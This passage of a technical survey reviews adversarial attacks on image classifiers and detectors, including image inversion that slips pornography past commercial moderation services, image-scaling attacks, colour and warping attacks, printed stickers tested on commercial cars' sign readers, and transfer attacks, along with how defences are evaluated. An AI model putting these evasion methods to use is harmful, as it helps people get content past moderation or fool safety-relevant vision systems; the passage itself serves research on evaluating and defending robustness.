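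Hosseini and colleagues attribute the differences between datasets to how much the training pictures vary. The birds in CIFAR-10 come in many colours, so a network learns not to rely on any one of them, whereas a stop sign is always red. Colour cannot fully explain the differences, since grey versions of the traffic signs gave nearly the same result. Adding shifted and mirrored digits to the MNIST training set lowered accuracy on negatives further, to 12.4%.

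A defender can easily train on negative images, but the result provides little evidence of how the classifier would handle a manipulation that nobody thought to include. These networks were also small and had small training sets. The more recent evidence on inversion comes from commercial products and uses a different measure.

### The 2026 audit of moderation services

*Old Tricks, New Models* (Alecci, Marchiori and colleagues, 2026) tested image-moderation services from OpenAI, Amazon and Google with about 600,000 queries, using seven simple manipulations, some of which researchers also use as a baseline for attacks that transfer between models. Five are linear: two kinds of blur, greyscale, inversion and a reordering of the colour channels. The other two are random noise and "salt and pepper", which turns scattered pixels black or white. Both make a separate random choice for every pixel,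 so the result can't be specified with a few numbers, and salt and pepper is closer to covering the picture with many tiny masks.

They tested all three services on 1,000 pornographic pictures. For each service, they counted only the pictures it had flagged as unsafe before any manipulation, which numbered at least 912. Inversion changed the decision to "safe" for 6.29%, 8.11% and 43.97% of the flagged pictures on the three services. Conversion to greyscale changed the decision for between 1% and 4%, and reordering the channels did so for between 0.8% and 3%.

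Even the lowest of the inversion rates matters for a site that receives millions of uploads, and anybody can invert a picture with a phone. Alecci and colleagues conclude that a site should not rely on such a service alone. The rates differ between services, and at least two of the products handle most negatives correctly, which means that the weakness is avoidable.

The researchers also tested one service on two broader collections, one of sexual, violent and self-harm images and one of memes. Inversion changed the service's decision on 34.66% of the flagged images in the first collection and 21.47% in the second. The service had originally flagged only 23% of the first collection and 12% of the second, so more of the flagged images may have been borderline cases, where any edit could change the decision. The higher rates therefore do not necessarily mean that inversion hides this content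 better.

For the blurs and the two kinds of noise, which can be made as strong as one likes, the attack needs some limit. A strong enough blur makes any picture acceptable because there is nothing left to see. Alecci and colleagues used a similarity score as the limit instead of a pixel distance. The basic version of this score, SSIM, compares a small window $w$ of the original with the same window $w'$ of the altered picture:

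$$\mathrm{SSIM}(w, w') = \frac{(2\mu\mu' + c_1)(2\sigma_{ww'} + c_2)}{(\mu^2 + \mu'^2 + c_1)(\sigma^2 + \sigma'^2 + c_2)}$$

Here $\mu$ and $\mu'$ are the average values in the two windows, $\sigma^2$ and $\sigma'^2$ their variances, $\sigma_{ww'}$ their covariance, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ small constants that prevent division by zero. Identical windows score 1. The audit's version repeats the comparison at several levels of detail.

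The SSIM limit did not apply to inversion, greyscale or channel reordering, which have no adjustable strength. SSIM would have been a poor measure of similarity for inverted images anyway. Inversion swaps light and dark, which reverses the sign of the covariance, so any window with visible structure gets a negative score. SSIM therefore rates an inverted image as less similar to its original than a blank square is, although the people in Hosseini's experiment recognised almost every inverted sign. The audit did not test human recognition, so the claim that the altered pictures remained recognisable rests on the researchers' own judgement.

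### Brightness, contrast and other everyday edits

Most pictures on the web have undergone some of these manipulations without anyone intending an attack. In *Robustness of Vision Foundation Models to Common Perturbations*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied nine everyday changes to pictures, including brightness, contrast, JPEG compression and simulated weather effects. They measured how far each change moved the embedding in six networks from the CLIP and DINOv2 families. For each kind of change, they used five evenly spaced strengths and computed the radius of the smallest ball containing all the resulting embeddings. A radius of zero would mean that the change had no effect on the embedding.

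Liu and colleagues found the networks generally unstable, though transformers were more stable than convolutional networks of similar size under every kind of change. One of the nine changes, a blur that imitates frosted glass, reduced an ImageNet classifier's accuracy by 9.4% on average across strengths. This average doesn't measure the worst case, so it can't replace an attack. But accuracy fell roughly linearly as the radius grew, and computing the radius requires no labels, so a company could use it to decide which of its own unlabelled pictures to search properly for the worst case.

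### Colour attacks with more freedom

Every colour manipulation so far treats all pixels alike. Chen, Wang and Chen (2020), in *Explore the Transformation Space for Adversarial Images*, wrote the general linear version as

$$p' = Ap + b$$

where $p$ holds the three colour values of a pixel, $A$ is a 3 by 3 table of weights and $b$ holds three constants. Twelve numbers therefore describe every colour change in the table at the start of this section. Twelve is too many for a fine grid, and Chen and colleagues searched with gradients, using full access to the classifier and aiming at a chosen wrong class.

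A single colour transformation applied to the whole image could fool the classifier, but the result often looked odd. The average SSIM was 0.85 for altered CIFAR-10 images and only 0.63 for photographs of house numbers. Chen and colleagues then sorted the pixels into 16 groups by colour and gave each group its own twelve-parameter transformation, which raised the scores to 0.94 and 0.84. This method is no longer linear, because a pixel's group depends on its colour. With one group per pixel, it would become an ordinary pixel-by-pixel perturbation, so increasing the number of groups moves the attack from a whole-image transformation towards a pixel-by-pixel one.

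Adding a slight stretch, shear or rotation made the changes even less visible. On CIFAR-10, the combined attack scored 0.965 for similarity, nearly as high as the 0.971 of a standard $L_2$ attack by Carlini and Wagner, although its $L_2$ distance from the originals was more than four times as large. On the house numbers, it was clearly more visible than the standard attack, with a similarity score of 0.86 compared with 0.96.

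Chen and colleagues also argue that their attack is harder to defend against. After they retrained the CIFAR-10 classifier on transformed pictures, it correctly classified about 51% of the strongest transformed examples. After similar retraining against norm-bounded attacks, it correctly classified about 77% of the strongest norm-bounded examples. But they had made all these test pictures to fool the original classifier and did not attack it again after retraining. New attacks would probably lower both figures, perhaps by different amounts.

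*Functional Adversarial Attacks* (Laidlaw and Feizi, 2019) dropped the requirement of linearity. The attacker picks one function $f$ and applies it to the colour of every pixel, so that all pixels of the same red become the same new red. Gamma correction, which does not fit the linear formula, is one such function. The attack assigns new colours to a grid of points in colour space and interpolates between them. It adjusts these new colours by gradient search, while limiting how far any colour may move and encouraging similar colours to move in similar directions. People notice a uniform change less than separate changes of the same size to each pixel, because edges and shading survive.

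The attack reduced a CIFAR-10 network's accuracy to 3.0%. As a defence, Laidlaw and Feizi also tried removing colour from all images before classification, but this lowered accuracy both with and without an attack.

"Functional Adversarial Attacks" proves that combining a functional attack with small changes to individual pixels can produce images that neither can produce alone. Suppose two grey pixels both have the value 0.8, and the attacker may brighten the whole image by up to 10% and also change each pixel by up to 0.03. Brightening takes both pixels to 0.88, and the individual changes can then take them to 0.91 and 0.85. Both values are more than 0.03 from the original 0.8, so individual changes could not have reached them, and brightening alone would have left the two pixels equal. One combination of attacks reduced the accuracy of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 classifier to 3.6%.

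### Warping the picture

An attacker can vary the positions of pixels as freely as their colours. Xiao and others published an attack in 2018, also described by Engstrom and colleagues, that gives every pixel its own small displacement. The attacker optimises the displacements to cause an error, while a smoothness requirement keeps neighbouring pixels moving together so that the picture bends instead of breaking up. For a CIFAR-10 image, the attacker sets two numbers for each of 1,024 pixels, compared with three numbers in total for a rotation and shift.

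Once the displacements are fixed, each new pixel value is still a weighted sum of old ones, but the attacker now works out the weights from the particular picture and network. Trying random combinations of 2,048 numbers is hopeless, so the attacker needs the gradient or a surrogate model that supplies one. The attack therefore loses the main advantage of the linear family, which is that the attacker doesn't need to know anything about the classifier.

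### Pictures that change when a program shrinks them

An image-scaling attack exploits a linear transformation that the system's owner applies. Many classifiers accept only one size of image, say 224 by 224 pixels, so a program shrinks every upload first. Write $S$ for the table of weights that does the shrinking. It has far fewer rows than columns, which means that a great many large pictures share the same small version. The attacker starts from a large picture $x$ and looks for the least noticeable change $\delta$ that makes the small version match a different picture $t$:

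$$\min_{\delta} \|\delta\|_2 \quad \text{such that} \quad S(x + \delta) \approx t$$

A person who opens the file sees $x$, and the classifier receives $t$.

How well this attack can work depends on how many pixels the shrinking program reads. For a picture of 896 by 896 pixels, the crudest method keeps one pixel from each 4 by 4 block and ignores the other fifteen. An attacker who changes only the kept pixels decides everything the classifier receives, while about 94% of the large picture stays untouched. The changed pixels look like a faint sprinkling of dots. If the program instead averages all sixteen pixels in each block, the attacker has to change the average of every block, and the second picture becomes visible in the first.

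The attacker has to know or guess the target size and the shrinking method, but does not need to know anything about the classifier. The same file works against any classifier that uses the same shrinking program. Retraining the classifier does not help, since it may label $t$ correctly. The owner can defend against the attack by shrinking pictures with proper averaging, the same kind of smoothing that makes networks steadier under small shifts. Where people review doubtful uploads, the owner can also show them the small version next to the original.

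## Surrogate attacks that stand in for realistic ones

Testers can measure some realistic attacks directly, such as inverting a picture, which anybody can do on a phone. Testing a sticker on a road sign is harder because it requires a printer, a sign, a camera and a stretch of road, and the weather affects the result. For attacks like this, testers often use a surrogate attack, a manipulation that is easier to compute or repeat than the realistic one. The conclusions they can draw about the realistic attack depend on how much the two attacks overlap and how thoroughly they searched.

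### Why testers rarely run the realistic attack

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested how commercial cars read altered signs. They needed an empty rooftop car park, sunny afternoons with nearly constant light, and four borrowed or rented cars. For safety, they drove at 5 miles an hour. They ran each test three times. Calculating statistical significance might have required more than thirty runs per test, which was not feasible. Results from different groups are also hard to compare. Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues (2022), in *REAP*, point out that researchers photograph their patches from different distances and angles, in different light, and sometimes use different printers.

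Some realistic attacks are slow even when they run entirely on a computer. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports timings for several attacks on a malware detector. PGD, which altered the list of numbers that the detector reads, took 0.002 seconds per example. AIMED, which altered the program file itself and ran it to check that it still worked, took 45.3 seconds. At those speeds, 1,500 examples take three seconds with PGD and about 19 hours with AIMED.

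AIMED also has no gradient to follow. PGD relies on how the loss responds to a very small step, but a program file either contains an extra piece of code or does not. Manipulations of photographs can pose a similar problem. JPEG compression rounds values, and a very small change to the original usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient through that step is zero almost everywhere. A tester can replace the rounding with a smooth function, but the search then runs on a slightly different manipulation from the one people use.

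### What a surrogate attack can prove

Let $R$ be the set of pictures that a realistic attacker could make from an image, and let $S$ be the set that the tester searches. Let $A(R)$ and $A(S)$ be the exact worst-case accuracies, meaning the share of test images for which the classifier is right on every picture in the set. If $S$ contains all of $R$, any realistic picture that fools the classifier is also in $S$, so $A(S) \le A(R)$. A defender who knew $A(S)$ would then know a guaranteed minimum accuracy against the realistic attacker.

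Testers seldom know $A(S)$. They run a search and record an accuracy $M(S)$ on the pictures it found. A search that misses some attacks makes the classifier look better than it is, so

$$M(S) \ge A(S) \le A(R)$$

and $M(S)$ can fall on either side of $A(R)$. Suppose the exact accuracy is 40% on $S$ and 60% on $R$. A thorough search might give 42%, which is 18 points too pessimistic about the realistic attacker. A poor search might give 75%, which is 15 points too optimistic. The tester sees only the 42% or the 75% and cannot tell which kind of error it contains.

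The position changes if the tester has a proof instead of a search, or if the surrogate set lies inside the realistic one:

| How the sets relate | What a search on $S$ gives for $A(R)$ | What a proof on $S$ gives for $A(R)$ |
|---|---|---|
| $S$ contains $R$ | No limit in either direction | A guaranteed minimum |
| $R$ contains $S$ | A maximum | No limit |
| Neither contains the other | No limit | No limit |

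The rotation grid of Engstrom and colleagues is an example of the second row. Anyone who controls an image file can rotate it by those angles, so the accuracy they measured is an upper bound on accuracy against such an attacker, however coarse the grid. PatchCleanser's certificates fit the first row because they cover every possible pattern inside a small square, including whatever a camera records of a printed sticker that fits in the square.

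### Norm-bounded changes as the usual surrogate

Most tests of image classifiers use norm-bounded perturbations. Gilmer and colleagues trace this partly to early work by Szegedy's group, which surprised researchers because people typically couldn't tell the altered images from the originals. Later papers used a norm limit to represent what people can perceive, although by 2018 the perturbations were usually large enough to see.

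Norm limits are also convenient. Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) note in *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality* that these limits apply to any task, are easy to compute and let an attack return efficiently to the permitted set after each step. RobustBench, a public leaderboard of defended models, began with $L_\infty$ and $L_2$ because researchers had studied them most. Its organisers also list benefits unrelated to attackers, such as networks that adapt better to new tasks or make decisions that are easier to interpret.

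RobustBench tests every model with AutoAttack, which counts an image as correctly classified only if all four of its attacks fail. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size, and one of these targets particular wrong classes. The third searches for the smallest change that alters the predicted class. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random square-shaped changes and keeps those that help. It needs only the model's scores, so it can succeed against a defence that makes the gradients useless. The tester does not have to tune any settings, which removes one common source of weak tests.

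These are the leading results. The $L_\infty$ figures for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) come from RobustBench and include attacks other than AutoAttack. The other two figures come from Bunzel and use AutoAttack alone.

| Dataset and limit | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, $L_\infty$ of 8/255 | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-100, $L_\infty$ of 8/255 | 75.22% | 42.66% |
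| ImageNet, $L_\infty$ of 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% |
| CIFAR-10, $L_2$ of 0.5 | 95.51% | 87.28% |

An ordinary network on the same CIFAR-10 leaderboard has 94.78% clean accuracy and 0.0% robust accuracy, so adversarial training greatly improves robustness to this attack. However, progress has slowed. In July 2026, the newest model Bunzel found on the leaderboard dated from 2024. The top CIFAR-10 network also used 300 million synthetic images in training.

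### When a better search reverses the ranking

A fixed test can miss attacks that a person would find by studying the defence. RobustBench's organisers say that adaptive attacks take a lot of time and cannot be standardised, so they restrict the kinds of model they accept and publish a second column with the best attack anyone has found. The second column matters most for defences that add something to an existing robust network:

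| Original network | Robust accuracy of the original | With the addition, under AutoAttack | With the addition, under the best known attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-94-16, CIFAR-10 | 73.71% | 75.28% | 73.10% |
| RaWideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 71.07% | 72.08% | 68.94% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-10 | 66.56% | 71.28% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-70-16, CIFAR-100 | 42.66% | 44.78% | 42.25% |

The additions seemed to raise accuracy by 1 to 5 points under AutoAttack, but all four networks were less accurate than the originals under the strongest known attacks.

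Three of the additions are the same operator, MeanSparse, which suppresses small variations in the network's internal features. To attack these networks, testers replaced the operator with a smooth approximation whenever they computed a gradient. The remaining addition is a block based on differential equations, and testers beat it with images they had made to fool the original network. (The 75.28% that Bunzel gives for the most robust CIFAR-10 model is the AutoAttack figure in the first row.)

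The measured robust accuracy of an older defence, k-Winners-Take-All, fell from 18.50% to 7.40%, mainly because testers restarted Square Attack 30 times. None of these tests changed which perturbations were permitted, so the differences are entirely due to weaker attacks missing adversarial examples that stronger ones found. Accuracy measured under the best known attacks may also be too high, and by different amounts, since testers have worked harder on some networks than on others.

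### A patch outside the limits

Even a perfect search would not make the usual norm limit informative about stickers, because the permitted set does not contain them. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If an attacker changes every one by the full 8/255, the $L_2$ size of the change is

$$\frac{8}{255} \times \sqrt{150{,}528} \approx 12.2$$

A patch of 50 by 50 pixels has 7,500 values. If it changes each by 0.5, its $L_2$ size is

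$$0.5 \times \sqrt{7{,}500} \approx 43.3$$

The patch is about 3.6 times as large by $L_2$ and 16 times as large by $L_\infty$, even though it changes only 5% of the picture. An $L_2$ limit of 43.3 would allow the patch, but would also let the attacker change every value in the picture by 0.11, or about 28/255. An $L_\infty$ limit of 0.5 would again let the attacker turn the whole picture plain grey.

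The two sets therefore fall in the last row of the table of bounds. A classifier with 100% certified accuracy at 8/255 could still fail on every picture with such a patch, and one that resisted every patch could fail on every faint pattern. Gilmer and colleagues had already demonstrated the first kind of failure in practice with lines drawn across digits.

### Changes inside the limit that alter the right answer

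A norm limit can also allow images whose correct label has changed. Florian Tramèr and others studied these cases in 2020 and called them invariance attacks, because the model's prediction stays the same when it should change.

Goodfellow's example has a 4 and a 9 that are only 2.83 apart in $L_2$ distance, so an attacker with an $L_2$ limit of 3 may replace the 4 with that 9. Because the starting image was a 4, the usual scoring counts the correct label, "9", as an error and treats "4" as robust. As Muthukumar and colleagues put it, robust accuracy measures the stability of the prediction rather than its correctness.

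Smaller limits can also make 100% robust accuracy impossible. The picture halfway between the two digits is about 1.42 from each. If the limit allows a change of that size, the attacker can reach the halfway picture from either digit, and any label the classifier gives it counts as an error for at least one of them. The distance between the closest pair in a dataset gives only an upper bound on a safe limit, since somebody could draw an ambiguous digit that is closer still.

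On photographs, the opposite problem is just as serious. Muthukumar and colleagues show a picture of a rose hip that is still recognisable after random noise, motion blur or a change in colour saturation. Each distortion changes at least one pixel value by 240/255, close to the maximum possible. A fourth change of the same $L_\infty$ size turns the picture into one of another class. Any $L_\infty$ limit that allows the three harmless distortions also allows the fourth.

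### Measuring a change by where it leads

Muthukumar and colleagues propose a measure called Projected Displacement, which depends on the direction of a change as well as its size. From a given picture $x$, a direction $u$ is unsafe if moving far enough along it would change the correct label. Write $g(x,u)$ for the distance to the edge of the class in that direction. The threat of a change $\delta$ is

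$$d(x,\delta) = \max_{u} \frac{\max(\langle \delta, u \rangle, 0)}{g(x,u)}$$

where $u$ ranges over the unsafe directions and $\langle \delta, u \rangle$ is how far $\delta$ moves the picture along $u$. (Strictly the outer maximum is a supremum, because there are infinitely many directions.) Suppose there were only one unsafe direction, with the edge of the class 10 units away. A change of 5 units straight towards the edge would have a threat of 0.5, one of 12 units would have a threat of 1.2, and one of 20 units at right angles would have a threat of 0.

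This is why strong noise can have a low threat. In a space of 150,528 dimensions, random noise with an $L_2$ size of 100 typically moves a picture only about 0.26 units along any one fixed direction, because the noise spreads across all the dimensions.

The exact measure guarantees that a change with a threat below 1 has not changed the label, because the change stops short of the edge in its own direction. But computing the exact measure requires knowing the correct label of every possible picture, so Muthukumar and colleagues estimate the unsafe directions from training images of other classes, which gives up the guarantee. They report that the estimate separates harmless from harmful changes about as well as DreamSim, a neural network trained on human judgements of similarity. Such networks are themselves open to adversarial attack.

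The set of changes below a given threat is convex, so a program can easily bring a change that exceeds the limit back into the set. Muthukumar and colleagues adapted AutoAttack to do this. A tester can also add information about the task, for example by giving more weight to the part of the picture that shows the object, or less to a confusion between two similar breeds of dog. The measure addresses whether a picture's label is still correct, but not whether any attacker could make the change or would want to, so the tester still needs a threat model to choose $R$.

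### Simulating the camera

A person who prints a sticker controls its design but not the angle, distance or light in which a camera will see it. Attackers usually account for this with expectation over transformation, a method that Anish Athalye and others published in 2018. The attacker lists possible viewing conditions and looks for a design that works well on average across them. Brown's patch was trained this way, with random positions, angles and sizes, and an attacker can also include changes in brightness. The gradient can pass through all of these transformations because they are linear.

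Printers impose a further limit because they cannot reproduce every colour that a screen can show. Attackers often add a penalty for unprintable colours to the loss. For each pixel, the penalty is the product of the distances between its colour and every colour on a list of printable ones. This product is zero if the pixel matches any colour on the list, so minimising the loss moves the search towards printable colours.

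Hingun and colleagues tested how closely such a simulation matches a photograph. They took 44 pairs of photographs, showing 11 real signs in four scenes with and without a patch, then rendered the patch digitally onto the photographs without one. Their best method models the lighting as a linear transformation of the patch's pixel values, $P' = \alpha P + \beta$, and calculates $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from the light and dark areas of the sign. For example, if the dark areas have a value of 0.15 and the light ones 0.55, $\alpha$ is 0.4 and $\beta$ is 0.15, so a patch that ranged from black to white keeps only 40% of its contrast.

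The rendered pixel values still differed from the photographed ones by a root mean square of 0.11, or about 28/255. A design that depends on differences of 8/255 between neighbouring pixels could easily behave differently on a real sign. However, much of the error may be an overall shift in colour, which would disturb the design less than random errors of the same size.

### Realistic rendering and simpler simulation compared

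Hingun and colleagues then built a benchmark of 14,651 traffic signs in street photographs, with a separate perspective and lighting adjustment for each sign. They compared it with the simpler simulation common in earlier work, which pastes a standard drawing of a sign, rotated by up to 15 degrees, onto a random background. They tested detectors, which have to find a sign as well as name it, and the attacker succeeds if the detector misses the sign or misclassifies it.

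The attacker had full access to each detector and made one patch for each of 11 sign shapes. The small patch measured 10 by 10 inches and the large one consisted of two 10 by 20 inch rectangles. On a stop sign 36 inches wide, they would cover about 9% and 37% of the surface. The table gives attack success rates:

| Detector | Small patch, simple simulation | Small patch, realistic rendering | Large patch, simple simulation | Large patch, realistic rendering |
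|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 73.1% | 39.2% | 99.6% | 82.0% |
| YOLOF | 88.6% | 38.9% | 100.0% | 86.1% |
| DINO (unrelated to DINOv2) | 56.9% | 28.0% | 96.4% | 83.5% |
| Faster R-CNN, adversarially trained | 43.9% | 5.1% | 98.8% | 53.6% |
| YOLOF, adversarially trained | 73.4% | 12.7% | 98.9% | 64.3% |
| DINO, adversarially trained | 22.6% | 0.1% | 52.7% | 4.3% |

The simpler simulation overstated the attack's success every time, but by a factor that varied, so a tester could not correct its figures by dividing them by two. For the small patch, it roughly doubled the success rate on the ordinary detectors and multiplied it by more than eight on the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN. It also made YOLOF look considerably weaker than Faster R-CNN, although the two were about equal with realistic rendering.

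Lighting accounted for more of the difference than perspective. Without the lighting adjustment, the success rate rose by 23 points for YOLOF and 14 for Faster R-CNN. Randomly varying the colours and adding noise while making the patch, as in expectation over transformation, hardly changed the results.

Hingun and colleagues conclude that patches on road signs may be less of a threat than people had believed. But a lower success rate might also come from a weaker search for the patch. When they made a separate patch for each sign, the success rate against the adversarially trained Faster R-CNN rose from 5.1% to 16.0%. The adversarially trained DINO missed fewer signs with a small patch (1.1%) than clean signs (6.1%), perhaps because it had learned to recognise the patches used in training. The attack's very low success rates against DINO might not hold for a different kind of patch, and Hingun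 and colleagues want more research before anyone relies on them.

### The same attacks on commercial cars

Wang and colleagues tested three published attacks on stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs. The attacks use printed stickers to stop a system from noticing the sign. Since the cars' software is secret, the researchers made each sticker on two other models and hoped that it would work on the car as well. The original papers had reported success rates for this kind of transfer between academic models:

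| Attack | Success rate in the original paper | Success rate on commercial cars |
|---|---|---|
| RP2 (2018) | 18.9% | 10% |
| SIB (2019) | 46.1% | 10% |
| FTE (2022) | 89.8% | 0% |
| Average | 51.6% | 6.67% |

None of the three groups had published their code, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the attacks. On the original models, the rebuilt attacks succeeded 60.5%, 84.5% and 98.7% of the time. The published rates were 63.5%, 60.5% and 98.8%, so errors in the rebuilt attacks are unlikely to explain the drop.

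The results were all or nothing, which the average doesn't show. Of 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and model, 28 failed in all three runs and two succeeded in all three. Both successes were on the stop sign in the same car. An attacker targeting that car could try the six stickers in turn and find two that worked in all three runs. For the other cars, zero successes show only that six particular stickers failed.

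Earlier tests on single cars had more alarming results. *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019) reported that printed signs consistently fooled a commercial system in real driving, and FTE had also fooled one unnamed car. Wang and colleagues estimate that their results apply to at least a third of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023, but that estimate counts every car sold by five brands, and they tested only one model from each of four.

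They also tested whether the cars keep detected signs in memory. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the place where it had been. Three of the four cars still reacted to it. An attack that hides a sign from such a car therefore has to work at every moment when the car might detect it, while an attack that makes the car detect a nonexistent sign has to work only once.

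If an attack fools the system with probability $q$ at each of $n$ independent moments, it hides a real sign throughout with probability $q^n$ and creates a false one at least once with probability $1-(1-q)^n$. With ten moments, an attack that works 90% of the time hides the sign on only 35% of approaches, while one that works 10% of the time creates a false sign on 65%. Real moments are not independent, since neighbouring video frames look alike, but hiding a sign is still harder than creating one. When Wang and colleagues rescored some earlier hiding attacks to allow for memory, success rates of roughly 50% to 90% fell to 6.6% or less, even with full access to the model. Expectation over transformation may be poorly suited to hiding attacks, because it improves average success across views, while the attacker needs to succeed even from the least favourable view.

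Memory cannot fully explain the results on the cars. The car that the stickers fooled has memory for stop signs, and no sticker fooled the car without it. Wang and colleagues call memory one potential major factor. The cars also differ from the academic models in their cameras, training data and networks, and the experiment cannot separate these causes.

### Training on unrealistic examples

A surrogate attack that measures the wrong thing could still be useful for training. Dyrmishi and colleagues examined this in three areas outside vision. For each they trained one model on unrealistic attacks and another on realistic ones, then tested both against a realistic attack. The table includes one of the three datasets they used for text and one of the three for botnets, which are networks of hijacked computers:

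| Task | Accuracy under realistic attack, ordinary training | After training on unrealistic examples | After training on realistic examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 5.49% | 9.34% | 17.72% |
| Botnet traffic | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Malicious software | 76.25% | 76.83% | 95.24% |

For text, the unrealistic attack replaced letters, changing "poorly executed comedy" to "pKorly executed comedy". The realistic attack replaced words with synonyms, changing the same phrase to "faintly executed comedy". For botnets and malware, the unrealistic attack was PGD, which produced lists of numbers that broke the rules of real network traffic or program files.

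Increasing the number of unrealistic examples did not help. Dyrmishi and colleagues trained for up to four times as long on the altered reviews and used four times as many malware examples, but neither gap closed.

To look for an explanation, they compared the direction and size of the unrealistic and realistic changes. The average cosine similarity, which is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, was 0.88 or more for botnets and about 0.9 for text, but only 0.39 for malware. They measured size by dividing the length of each change by the distance from the original to the nearest real example of the class the attacker wanted. For malware, this ratio was 0.02 with PGD and 42.26 with AIMED. For botnets, both attacks also made their largest change to the same feature, the number of bytes sent through one network port.

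This explanation is plausible but not established, since it rests on only three tasks. In the malware task, the detector was a random forest, which provides no gradients, so the researchers made the PGD examples on a separate neural network. That substitution may account for some of PGD's failure.

Images differ from all three cases in that any array of pixel values in the permitted range is a valid picture, and somebody who controls the file can submit it. A made-up list of traffic statistics, by contrast, may correspond to no possible traffic. A pixel change is unrealistic if no attacker needs it, or if nobody could produce it with a physical object in front of a camera.

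The comparison of direction and size does carry over. Take a change of exactly 8/255 up or down in every value of a 224 by 224 image, and a 50 by 50 patch that changes its own values by 0.5. Even if the two agree in sign at every value inside the patch, their cosine similarity is only

$$\sqrt{\frac{7{,}500}{150{,}528}} \approx 0.22$$

which is lower than the 0.39 for malicious software, and the patch is 3.6 times as large. By the criteria of Dyrmishi and colleagues, training on norm-bounded changes should give little protection against such a patch. The calculation compares pixels, however, whereas for text the researchers compared the model's internal features, where two changes that look unrelated in the picture might have similar effects.

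## Surrogate models and attacks that transfer

Researchers who tested stickers on commercial cars could not see the cars' software, so they designed the stickers using other models, and most of the stickers failed. A transfer attack can fail because the target resists the manipulation or because the surrogate model is too unlike the target. A tester who confuses the two may conclude that a classifier is safe when the surrogate was a poor match.

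### Attacking one model to fool another

A transfer attack has three steps. The attacker first obtains a surrogate model, either by downloading a trained one or by training one on labelled pictures. The attacker then runs a gradient attack such as PGD on the surrogate instead of the target. Finally, the attacker submits the resulting image to the target, hoping it causes the same error. The attacker doesn't need to query the target while searching for the image, so a single submission can be enough. This suits an attacker whose account the site will ban after one failed upload.

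How much of the attack carries over depends, to a first approximation, on the angle between the two models' gradients. Write $g_s$ and $g_t$ for the gradients of the surrogate's and the target's loss with respect to the image. If the attacker takes one small step of $L_2$ size $\varepsilon$ along $g_s$, the target's loss rises by about

$$\Delta L_t \approx \varepsilon \, \|g_t\|_2 \, \cos(g_s, g_t)$$

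A random direction in a colour image of 224 by 224 pixels typically has a cosine of about 0.0026 with the target's gradient. A surrogate gradient with a cosine of 0.1 would therefore raise the target's loss about 39 times as much as random noise of the same size, but only a tenth as much as the target's own gradient. Attackers can compensate by making larger changes to the image, and studies of transfer on ImageNet commonly allow changes of up to 16/255, four times the usual limit in white-box tests.

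### Why separately trained models share errors

*RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) collects about ten explanations for why two models should have similar gradients. One is that models trained for the same task learn similar boundaries between the classes, so a change that crosses one model's boundary often crosses the other's. Another is that the training pictures contain faint patterns that go with particular labels but that people do not notice. Networks trained on these pictures learn to use the same patterns, so an attack that changes the patterns works on all of the networks. A third is that the adversarial examples around a picture fill a region with many dimensions, and the regions for two models partly overlap.

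These explanations are compatible, but Djilani and colleagues point out a weakness in the evidence for most of them: researchers usually tested them with large changes to the images, on networks with weak defences or none.

An attack can also overfit its surrogate, much as a classifier can overfit its training images. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Good Practices in Evaluating Transfer Adversarial Attacks*, found signs of this in attacks that carry momentum from one step to the next. The attacks' success on other networks levelled off within ten steps, and further steps sometimes reduced it. A common remedy is to average the gradient over several altered copies of the image, so that the attack does not depend on one exact arrangement of pixels. When Zhao and colleagues compared five such methods using the same number of copies for each, the oldest, which randomly resizes and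 pads the image, beat all the newer ones. Some earlier comparisons had given the newer methods several copies and the older ones only one.

### Attacks that query the target

An attacker who can submit test images may not need a surrogate. If the target returns scores, the attacker can estimate its gradient by raising one pixel value at a time by a small amount $h$:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{L(x + h e_i) - L(x)}{h}$$

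where $e_i$ is 1 at position $i$ and 0 elsewhere. For a 224 by 224 image, a single gradient would take 150,529 queries, so later attacks estimate it from a smaller number of random directions. Others, such as Square Attack, do without a gradient.

*SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"; Suya, Suri and colleagues, 2023) describes a third group, hybrid attacks, which use both a surrogate and queries to the target. Some begin the query search from an image that already fools the surrogate. Others use the target's outputs to improve the surrogate, or to decide how much weight to give each of several surrogates.

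A query attack relies on the target's own behaviour, so a poor surrogate does not weaken it. But it needs many queries, which real systems often do not allow.

### When the attacker has the wrong data or architecture

Most transfer experiments give the attacker the target's own training images. Alecci, Conti and colleagues (2023) ran into the problem with this when they tried to test large companies' models without knowing what data the companies had used. Their experiment in *Your Attack Is Too DUMB* varies the source of the dataset, the model's architecture and the class balance.

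The researchers set three tasks: telling bicycles from motorbikes, cats from dogs, and men from women. For each task they collected 10,000 pictures through Bing and another 10,000 through Google. On each collection they trained three networks, AlexNet, ResNet18 and VGG11, at four levels of balance, with the first class in each pair making up between 50% and 20% of the training pictures. This gave 24 models per task, and each served as the surrogate against all 24. The researchers computed seven kinds of attack on the surrogates, with a loose limit on visible change (an average SSIM of at least 0.4), and counted only pictures that the models had classified correctly before the attack.

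Architecture mattered most. All the attacks did better when the surrogate and the target shared an architecture, and had very little success otherwise. TI-FGSM, the only one of the seven designed to transfer, fooled the target on nearly every picture of men and women in four of the eight combinations of match and mismatch. When everything matches, however, the surrogate and the target are the same model, so the attack is white-box. Attacks also transferred better on the harder task of telling men from women than on telling bicycles from motorbikes, where the models made almost no errors without an attack.

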